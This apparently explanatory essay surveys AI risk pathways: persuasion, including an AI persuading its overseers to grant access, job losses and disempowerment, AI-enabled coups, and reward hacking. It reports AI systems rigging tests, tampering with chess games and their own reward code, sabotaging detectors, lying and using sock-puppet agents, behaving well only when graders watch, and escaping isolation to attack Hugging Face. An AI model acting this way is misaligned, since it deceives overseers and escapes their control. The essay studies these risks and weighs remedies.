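A persuader's gain depends on how many people it reaches as well as on its effect on each person. Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters to hold an open conversation with its chatbot, and each conversation has the 21-point effect found in the experiment on basic income. The campaign's share of the vote would rise by 0.42 points. A company that secretly instructs an assistant used by 40% of voters would gain almost as much, 0.4 points, with an effect of only 1 point per user. Either gain could reverse a half-point loss, but not a five-point one. The real gains would probably be smaller, since Velez and colleagues expect less effect on polarised issues and in prominent elections.

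Persuading officials would require reaching far fewer people. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) mentions a general's belief that all the other generals support a coup, which can become true if enough generals hold it. A small group could plausibly seize power this way, but the experiments described here tested persuasion on online volunteers and ordinary voters, not on generals with their careers and lives at stake.

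The last steps to catastrophe are mostly conjecture. Elected leaders have dismantled democracies before, so an election swayed by AI could plausibly end the same way. But regimes that began this way have also fallen, and no persuasion experiment has shown whether AI could keep one in power permanently. Linch suggests that persuasive AI could entrench preferences that people would otherwise abandon on reflection. For that to last, the regime would have to keep control of the AI and shut out competing messages for generations.

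### Losing shared facts

Manipulation could also be a risk factor, like the distrust in the blackout example. It would have to leave many people with false beliefs that weaken the response to a disaster.

Some evidence supports the step from AI to false beliefs. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people suspected lying. Because persuasive models tend to be less accurate, a campaign that chose its model purely for persuasiveness might unintentionally spread more errors. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* describes a pessimistic scenario in which rival camps compete to find, distort or invent facts for their models to use, until people stop valuing facts at all.

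Other evidence suggests that AI can also reduce false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which talking to AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, with a larger effect than that of the open conversation in their own study. A population that asked accurate chatbots about a new disease might agree on more facts than one that relied on rumours. The overall effect depends on what AI replaces, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

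False beliefs could plausibly cause the response to a crisis to fail, but this effect is hard to measure. Someone who changes their mind about a tax in a survey may still leave home when firefighters tell them to. To estimate the danger, researchers would have to study whether AI makes people less likely to follow accurate warnings, and whether this effect lasts until a crisis.

### Persuading the overseers

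An AI system with aims of its own might try to persuade the people who are supposed to control it. It could argue that a failed safety test was faulty, or that it needs access to more computers. If they agreed, the system might gain enough access to prevent anyone from stopping it. Hackenburg and colleagues list human auditors' judgements among the decisions a misaligned system might try to influence.

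Here persuasion could be a step towards loss of control. Low reach limits covert persuasion of voters, but it would be much less of an obstacle in this case, because the system would need to convince only a few people whose job is to read its work every day. The effect would not have to last for months either, because somebody can grant access in a minute.

The experiments show that AI can argue well enough to change some people's minds, but not that a system would have harmful aims, that it would pursue them through persuasion, or that experienced overseers would believe it. Overseers know that the system might mislead them, and they can check its claims with colleagues and other tools. But they may be tired or under pressure to release a product. A system that learned in training to flatter people might also mislead its overseers without planning to escape.

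Linch considers superhuman persuasion a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover. Linch's standard for this ability is something like being substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, not having hypnotic powers. But Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that AI will gain this ability before it can fully automate AI research. An AI that can automate that research might be able to gain power in other ways, such as hacking, without needing to persuade anyone.

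### Is the threat overstated?

Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. In ordinary use, most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, and Velez and colleagues note that those who do are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change. AI may not be a great bargain for campaigns either. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods.

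Voters also hear from more than one side. If both parties use equally persuasive chatbots, their effects may largely cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a developer could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them.

People who take the threat seriously reply that a long-term assistant differs from an advertisement because it may have a record of a user's worries and earlier conversations, and may give useful advice for years before it brings up politics. The fading of a message's persuasive effect would also matter less if the assistant could repeat the message.

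In the eight-week experiment, weekly surveys found no sign that the effect was growing, which is direct evidence against a simple version of this reply. But eight weeks is short compared with years, and Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained their assistant. They changed only its instructions and did not train it to be more persuasive, and the participants knew they were in a study. A determined company might persuade people more effectively, though it would also be easier to catch. So there is a good case that covert persuasion of the public is weaker than many people feared, at least for now. That case has little bearing on overseers, because the system already has their attention.

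### Which remedies fit which danger?

Labels and provenance marks are mainly a defence against fake media. A label tells viewers that AI made a video, and a provenance mark is a record, attached to or hidden in a file, of where the file came from. An emergency agency could mark its real announcements so that news organisations could reject imitations, which would help people agree on the facts during a disaster. But a missing mark proves little while many honest people don't use them.

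Labelling of AI campaign ads was patchy in the midterms. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a report in which more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the patchy labelling to differences between state laws. Even complete labelling would do little to counter persuasive arguments, because labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Labels could still let voters know when they are texting with a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold such conversations.

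Independent audits are a better defence against a company that secretly favours one side. Covert persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers, so Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly ask it the same questions and check whether the answers change politically. A model that a campaign runs on its own computers would be much harder to audit, and the 2025 experiments showed that a small open-weight model, which a campaign could run itself, can be persuasive.

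Training AI to be honest could help the public by reducing the number of false claims in circulation, and it could help overseers because an honest system would not lie about a failed safety test. But an honest system could still be persuasive, since false claims added little to the models' persuasiveness. It could also mislead overseers by choosing which true facts to mention, so the training would have to discourage that too.

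Developers can also limit what a persuasive system can achieve. They could require it to argue in short messages. This restriction removed AI's advantage over the best debaters, although it remained as persuasive as they were. A compulsory delay would give overseers time to check the system's claims, but its persuasive effect may not wear off in that time. In one experiment, more than a third of the effect lasted a month.

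A stronger rule is to base important permissions on tests whose results the system can't change by persuasion, and to require approval from several people. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of persuading any one reviewer to give it dangerous access. If two reviewers must agree and they judge independently, the chance falls to 1%. If both rely on the same persuasive report from the system, the chance could stay close to 10%, so at least one of them should examine the evidence without reading the system's account of it.

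## Could job losses from AI lead to a catastrophe?

Requiring several people to approve a decision is a safeguard only while people hold the jobs that let them refuse. AI may take many of those jobs, and researchers see two ways this could contribute to a catastrophe. Mass unemployment could cause unrest and weaken the institutions a country relies on in a crisis. Governments and companies that no longer need people as workers, soldiers or taxpayers could also lose their main reason to treat them well.

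### How many jobs has AI taken so far?

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would predict, according to a November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

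The estimate compares the actual number of white-collar jobs today, about 31.9 million, with the roughly 33.4 million there would be if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. If employment would have ended up 3% below that trend even without AI, then about a million of the 1.5 million missing jobs have nothing to do with AI.

There are good reasons to think it might have. Interest rates rose, and companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back. The decline in office-based industries also started long before AI threatened widespread job losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). A different choice of jobs and baseline can also make the gap larger. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's chief economist, Levanon, bases the figure in its title on five office-based industries.

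*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of job losses across the whole economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. This was mainly because employers hired fewer of them, especially where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. It remained when they left out technology firms or took account of interest rates, but it shrank when they took account of education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

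A gap of this kind doesn't measure how many young people are out of work. Suppose that 100 young people have exposed jobs and 100 have other jobs. In the next generation of 200, ten who would have become programmers become nurses instead, so 90 have exposed jobs and 110 have other jobs. Exposed employment is now 18% lower than if it had grown as fast as other employment, yet all 200 people have jobs.

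This may partly explain why unemployment figures look better. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026. It also did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree, even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one as unemployed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses government survey records to track how often young people without a job move into the most exposed occupations. It found almost no change relative to older workers, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of a quarter.

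The timing of the fall in job vacancies also casts doubt on AI as the main cause. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a finding that vacancies in highly exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and have since fallen about equally for junior and senior staff. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior vacancies should have fallen more than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet, the economists who made that finding, warn in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that viewing young workers' troubles only in terms of AI could lead to the wrong remedies. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, concludes that AI's overall effect on employment is probably small, though AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties.

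US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, partly because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the rate can stay low while fewer people work.

The calm may also be temporary. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will start to displace more workers after 2027, and an estimate that up to 9% could lose their jobs during the transition. Several recessions between the early 1980s and 2020 reduced the share of Americans in routine work, such as clerical jobs, and that share never recovered. The next recession could therefore reveal an effect of AI on jobs that steady growth has hidden. Another Goldman report, described in *There Are Now Growing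 Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026), found a rising link between AI exposure and unemployment in fields outside technology, such as finance and telecommunications.

### From unemployment to unrest

*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) quotes Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, warning of "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country and our democracy". For unemployment to lead to a catastrophe, many people would have to stay out of work long enough to turn against their government, and the unrest would have to cripple its institutions. People would then have to die on a very large scale, for example in a civil war, under a brutal new regime or in a pandemic that the weakened government failed to contain. Unemployment would be a risk factor, like the distrust in the blackout example.

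Mass unemployment in the early 1930s helped the Nazis win power in Germany, and they then started a war that killed tens of millions of people. But the United States had comparable unemployment and remained a democracy. The effect of unemployment seems to depend heavily on how strong a country's institutions are and how its government responds.

AI would also have to destroy far more jobs than it has so far. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 without bringing down the government. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause a longer period of unemployment as bad as that of 2009–13. Berger expects painful and sometimes rapid changes in which jobs exist, with lower pay for some workers.

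Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more pessimistic in May 2025, predicting that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. A rate of 4.0% eighteen months later gives this prediction little support, but doesn't refute it, because most of the five years is still to come. None of these forecasts includes an estimate of how much a given rise in unemployment would add to the risk of a catastrophe, which Ord's test for a risk factor requires.

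### Why might institutions stop serving people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise even in a rich and peaceful country. It argues that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve human needs today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy.

The other reason is that these institutions need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them cooperative.

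Next, AI becomes able to do nearly all of this work better or more cheaply. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them, and a government that relies on human analysts and soldiers fears falling behind its rivals. People can lose influence without anyone intending it, because each decision to replace them may make sense on its own.

As AI replaces workers, they earn less, so companies have less reason to make what workers want, and strikes put less pressure on employers. The government also collects more tax from AI businesses and less from people's work, so it loses less revenue by neglecting people. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on work, and closing schools would eventually make workers 10% less productive. The closures would cost it 9% of its revenue. If taxes on work brought in only 10%, the closures would cost it 1%, which might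 be less than it saved on teachers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live comfortably on investments or government payments but decide very little. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford to live. Chin bases a flowchart for gradual loss of control on the more severe outcome, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come late in the chain of events, for example by meeting people's basic needs.

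Either outcome could be permanent. Regimes that failed to meet basic needs have eventually collapsed because they depended on the people they were failing. A regime whose economy and army could run without people would not have that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore offer a reason why people could not recover, which Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis lacks. Making individual AI systems obedient would not prevent either outcome, because every system might be doing what its owner asked.

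### How economy, state and culture could reinforce the loss

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence the other institutions that might be expected to correct them. If companies replaced too many workers, for example, voters could demand a law against it. But a company that saves money by replacing staff can spend some of it on lobbying against limits on automation. Weaker limits let it replace more staff, which gives it more money for lobbying.

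Cultural changes and government use of AI can strengthen this loop. People who get their news, entertainment and companionship from AI may find it natural to leave more decisions to AI, and a government that uses AI for surveillance can stop protests before they grow. Some of this can happen without new technology. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both laws and public attitudes.

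If the state taxes AI businesses and pays everybody an income, people no longer depend on an employer. But this can create another problem, because people then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

Most of today's job losses are not steps in this process. A copywriter who loses her job to AI and becomes a nurse keeps her bargaining power, because somebody still needs her work. AI's growing ability to do people's work would be the cause of both her job loss and any later disempowerment, and finding her a new job would not slow that growth.

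People could be at risk even while wages are good. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do all of them.

### Coups without soldiers

A small group could also use AI to seize power deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that a coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can refuse to carry out orders. Leaders who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to themselves would no longer need that cooperation.

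Suppose a coup succeeds only if 100 officers all obey, and each has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 obey is about 0.6%. If AI systems that always obey replace 90 of the officers, the chance rises to about 60%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do and may all join a coup that looks likely to succeed, so human refusal is probably a weaker protection than this example implies.

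Davidson and colleagues describe two other dangers. The leaders of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, which would pass the army's tests and then help carry out a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning until they were powerful enough to take over.

The chance of a coup depends much more on which jobs AI takes than on how many. Automating a million accounting jobs would barely change it, but automating a few thousand posts in the army, police and intelligence services could change it a great deal. The danger comes from systems that obey one person even when the orders are unlawful. Systems that reliably refused such orders could even make a coup less likely, since human officers have taken part in many coups.

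### Lessons from oil states and past automation

Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated country with a rentier state, whose government is funded by income such as oil revenue rather than by taxing its citizens. Such a government has less reason to listen to its citizens and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Rentier states are some evidence that governments become less responsive when they need people less.

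However, some oil states were autocratic before they found oil, so oil may have shaped their politics less than it seems. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found a large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive if they exist before the money arrives. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and even the richest oil states still employ human soldiers and officials. A fully automated state would need its people less than any of these countries do.

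Past automation is more reassuring. Democracy spread during the two centuries in which machines replaced weavers and clerks, and labour's share of American GDP has stayed close to 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex work, whereas AI could do the complex work too.

People mainly disagree about whether it will do so in practice. Lichtenberg cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who compares AI to a crane, which lifts the steel while people still build the skyscraper. As AI does more of the central tasks in a job, Narayanan expects people to spend more time checking and supervising. Companies may also automate more slowly than competition seems to require. The political writer Richard Hanania suggests managers will keep staff to have loyal allies, or someone to share the blame when things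 go wrong.

A lasting fall in labour's share of GDP would count against this view. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking that share and AI's share of the economy. They also propose counting the major corporate decisions that AI systems make, because people could keep their salaries long after they stop making important decisions.

### Could people use their legal powers to stop it?

People would not lose their property or their votes just because they lost their jobs, and those who owned shares in AI companies could even become richer. But wealth doesn't guarantee power. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The comparison is not entirely discouraging, since the aristocrats did not starve.

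Votes may protect people whose work is no longer needed. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. This is a counterexample to the idea that institutions serve only people whose work they need. But pensioners also have the support of younger workers, who expect to grow old themselves. If hardly anybody worked, voters would have no such allies and would depend on a state that could ignore an election without losing workers or soldiers.

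Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe only the feedback that makes matters worse. The paper argues that people also organise, form coalitions and resist technologies that threaten them, so a society would be unlikely to reach catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenarios unfold, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and argue that economic competition and AI surveillance could defeat it. Neither side measures how strong the opposition would be.

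Jedlička suggests instead that the expectation of extremely powerful AI could set off a sudden social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a *social singularity*, before any such system exists. Resistance to automation might then prevent disempowerment but cause the unrest that other people fear.

### Which remedies address which danger?

Retraining could reduce the risk of unrest by helping people back into work. RAISE US has more than $500 million for education and training, and is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade. Only one in seven of them could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Divided among all 11 million, $500 million would come to about $45 each, so these programmes can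 only be a trial for something much larger. Retraining also has little value if AI can soon do the new job too.

**Income support** would work even if there were no new jobs, and it could reach someone laid off this year within weeks. It could prevent much hardship and anger. But people who live on a government payment can't go on strike, so they would have little except their votes to defend that payment.

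Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, argues for full employment rather than reliance on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. When employers compete for staff, workers can turn down a bad offer. Carers can also put pressure on a government by stopping work, as long as machines can't replace them.

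**Broad ownership** of AI companies would give people an income that a government could not cancel as easily as welfare benefits, and some influence over the companies if the shares came with votes. However, shares that paid $2,000 a year would not replace a $50,000 salary. People who needed money might also sell their shares, which would concentrate ownership again. A national fund could prevent this by holding the shares for everybody, but whoever ran the fund would then control the votes.

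**Limits on automating the state** address power directly but don't help workers who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They expect limits on AI to work only for a time, because people will try harder to get around a limit the more they lose by it. A country that gives up the benefits of AI while others keep them may also fall behind.

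This problem is probably least severe for the police. A government may feel it has to automate its air defences because its rivals have, but it gains little against those rivals by automating the officers who face its own protesters. Those are also the officers whose ability to refuse an order matters most.

Davidson and colleagues add protections against plotters who control the AI itself. They recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical government work from independent suppliers. If one company's systems ran an entire army, a single hidden loyalty could be enough for a coup. With several suppliers, the plotters would have to corrupt more than one without anybody noticing.

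## When AI systems flatter or cheat, is it the same failure as loss of control?

Training can give an AI system aims that nobody chose, unlike a secret loyalty, which someone has to plant. Many researchers think this already happens on a small scale when chatbots flatter their users or coding agents cheat on tests. Developers train models to earn high scores, which don't perfectly measure good behaviour. If a much more capable system had the same flaw, the argument goes, people could lose control of it.

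### Two everyday failures

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in training or testing without doing what the developers wanted the score to measure. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to repair an online shop's checkout page and judges the work by whether automatic tests pass. The agent can't find the fault, so it rewrites the tests so that they always pass. The page then looks repaired to the programmer, although customers still can't pay.

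The problem is older than chatbots. In 2016, an OpenAI system learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. It never finished the race, because it earned more points by circling and hitting the same few targets. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's model o3 to beat a chess program it had no chance of beating. In 88% of its runs, o3 tampered with the game, and it never won fairly. An older model, o1-preview, tried to tamper in 36% of its runs.

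*Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose a woman plans to put her savings into a restaurant on a street where three others have just closed. She asks a chatbot for its opinion, and it calls the plan bold and well thought out. Pleased, she gives the answer a thumbs-up, but the developer can't learn from that rating whether the restaurant will survive.

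In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after a few days because the updated model flattered people too much. The company later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

### The common-cause argument

Flattery and cheating can both come from *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. The grader may be a person, a set of tests or another AI model. If the grader sometimes rewards flattery or rigged tests, training reinforces those too.

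In Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, criticized the practice of training models on people's ratings. According to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), they called the method, which Christiano helped develop, a temporary fix because it gives AI an incentive to score highly without teaching it to help people. Hinton added that getting an AI to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

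Christiano's example came from one of AISI's tests. To complete a task, an agent running Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A person who maintained the software, and who had no part in the test, blocked it, so the agent lied and created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and support the request.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training could produce behaviour like this even when developers punish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 2 points whenever a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. It completes the task 40% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks the rule. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, breaking the rule earns an average of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, compared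 with 0.4 for obeying. Training will therefore favour breaking the rule, and would favour obeying it only if the monitor caught more than a quarter of violations. Baum concludes that such an agent may come to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want.

Christiano fears that this ends in a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" and people are powerless to stop them (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His estimate for the coming year is about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These are one researcher's judgements. Nobody can calculate such a probability from how often models cheat, because several steps lie between cheating on a test and a takeover,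 and there is much less evidence for the later steps.

### Does misbehaviour spread?

If flattery, cheating and worse behaviour have a common cause, training a model to do one of them might make the others more likely. Several experiments have tested this.

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game. The first rewarded agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to the code that calculated its own reward, which none of the earlier tasks had involved. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. Gaming the earlier tasks did spread to reward tampering, but very rarely. Because those tasks included much more than flattery, the result doesn't show that a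 model that only flatters people will go on to tamper with its reward.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as harmful advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. This spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour is known as *emergent misalignment*.

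In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Because the code was the same in both versions, the misalignment in the original version seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant, namely that it was deceiving its users rather than helping a teacher.

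Nobody trains a commercial model on thousands of examples of sabotage, however. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an experiment closer to real training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it became worse on every measure of misalignment they used, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

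MacDiarmid and colleagues found three ways to prevent most of the spread from cheating to misalignment on other tasks. They could stop the model from cheating, make its safety training more varied, or add a line to its training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable there. With the added line, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on other tasks fell by 75% to 90%. This may be because the model no longer learned to associate high scores with breaking the rules.

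This result supports the common-cause argument because it shows that cheating can lead to worse behaviour. It also complicates the argument, because cheating doesn't have to lead there, and a model that cheats almost all the time can be safer in other respects than one that cheats less. The remedy is also imperfect. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which models trained this way still picked up undesirable behaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that an Anthropic study of August 2026 again linked cheating to more serious misbehaviour.

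### Learning to please the grader

Unlike the boat that went round in circles, a modern language model has a concept of a grader, and it may work out what its grader checks and act accordingly. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking, since either can occur without the other. The boat was reward hacking but not reward-seeking. A model that considers rigging its tests, and decides not to because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. It does what its developers want, but it might stop if it thought nobody would check.

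Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that acts to get a high grade behaves the same as one that acts to help the user, as long as the grader rewards helping the user. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one way of writing code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both ways of writing the code were equally good, so if each copy switched to the one its grader supposedly preferred, it was following the grader and not the users.

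They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between users and the company's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. Training therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular.

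In a second test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents it had read described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it had reason to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

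Højmark and colleagues also tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 33 percentage points. In versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the shift was 86 points. This fits Anthropic's finding that learning to cheat can change a model more generally.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) found no effect when trying to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or a different kind, but nobody has established the reason.

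*Physics of RL*, which studies reward-seeking in a simple mathematical model, hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model practises 1,000 times. If there are only ten kinds of task, it practises each kind 100 times and can learn a separate trick for each. If all 1,000 tasks are different, it uses each trick only once. But the habit of working out what the grader will check is useful every time, so training reinforces it far more than any single trick. If this is right, developers face a trade-off, because variety also makes a model useful for many kinds of work.

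*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers have mostly argued about these pressures qualitatively, and measurements would let them test arguments like the one about variety.

### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing independent measurements in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The rates vary widely between models, as these examples from the tracker and from InternetUA's report on it show.

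| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, a model that did a million tasks a day would cheat on 8,000 of them. But the rate in everyday use may be quite different from the rate in scenarios that researchers wrote to find cheating.

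Models seem to cheat more on hacking tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Strict instructions lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. AISI found similar results with five models, most of which would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

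Some newer models cheat more than earlier ones, while others cheat less. o3 tampered at chess much more often than o1-preview did. Højmark and colleagues report that in 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, recorded more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. Yet OpenAI's newer models have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker. A developer can apparently reduce cheating a great deal when it tries.

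However, a low rate of cheating may mean either that the model has learned to do what people want or that it has learned that graders now catch cheats. Højmark and colleagues show examples of the second, including a model that recognised the experiment as a test and reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The most worrying kind of reward-seeker could therefore get an excellent score on a public test of cheating.

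### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known incident of this sort happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual restrictions reduced. Agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 of their actions.

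METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored, which differs slightly from the usual account, repeated by InternetUA, that they were looking for the answers. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

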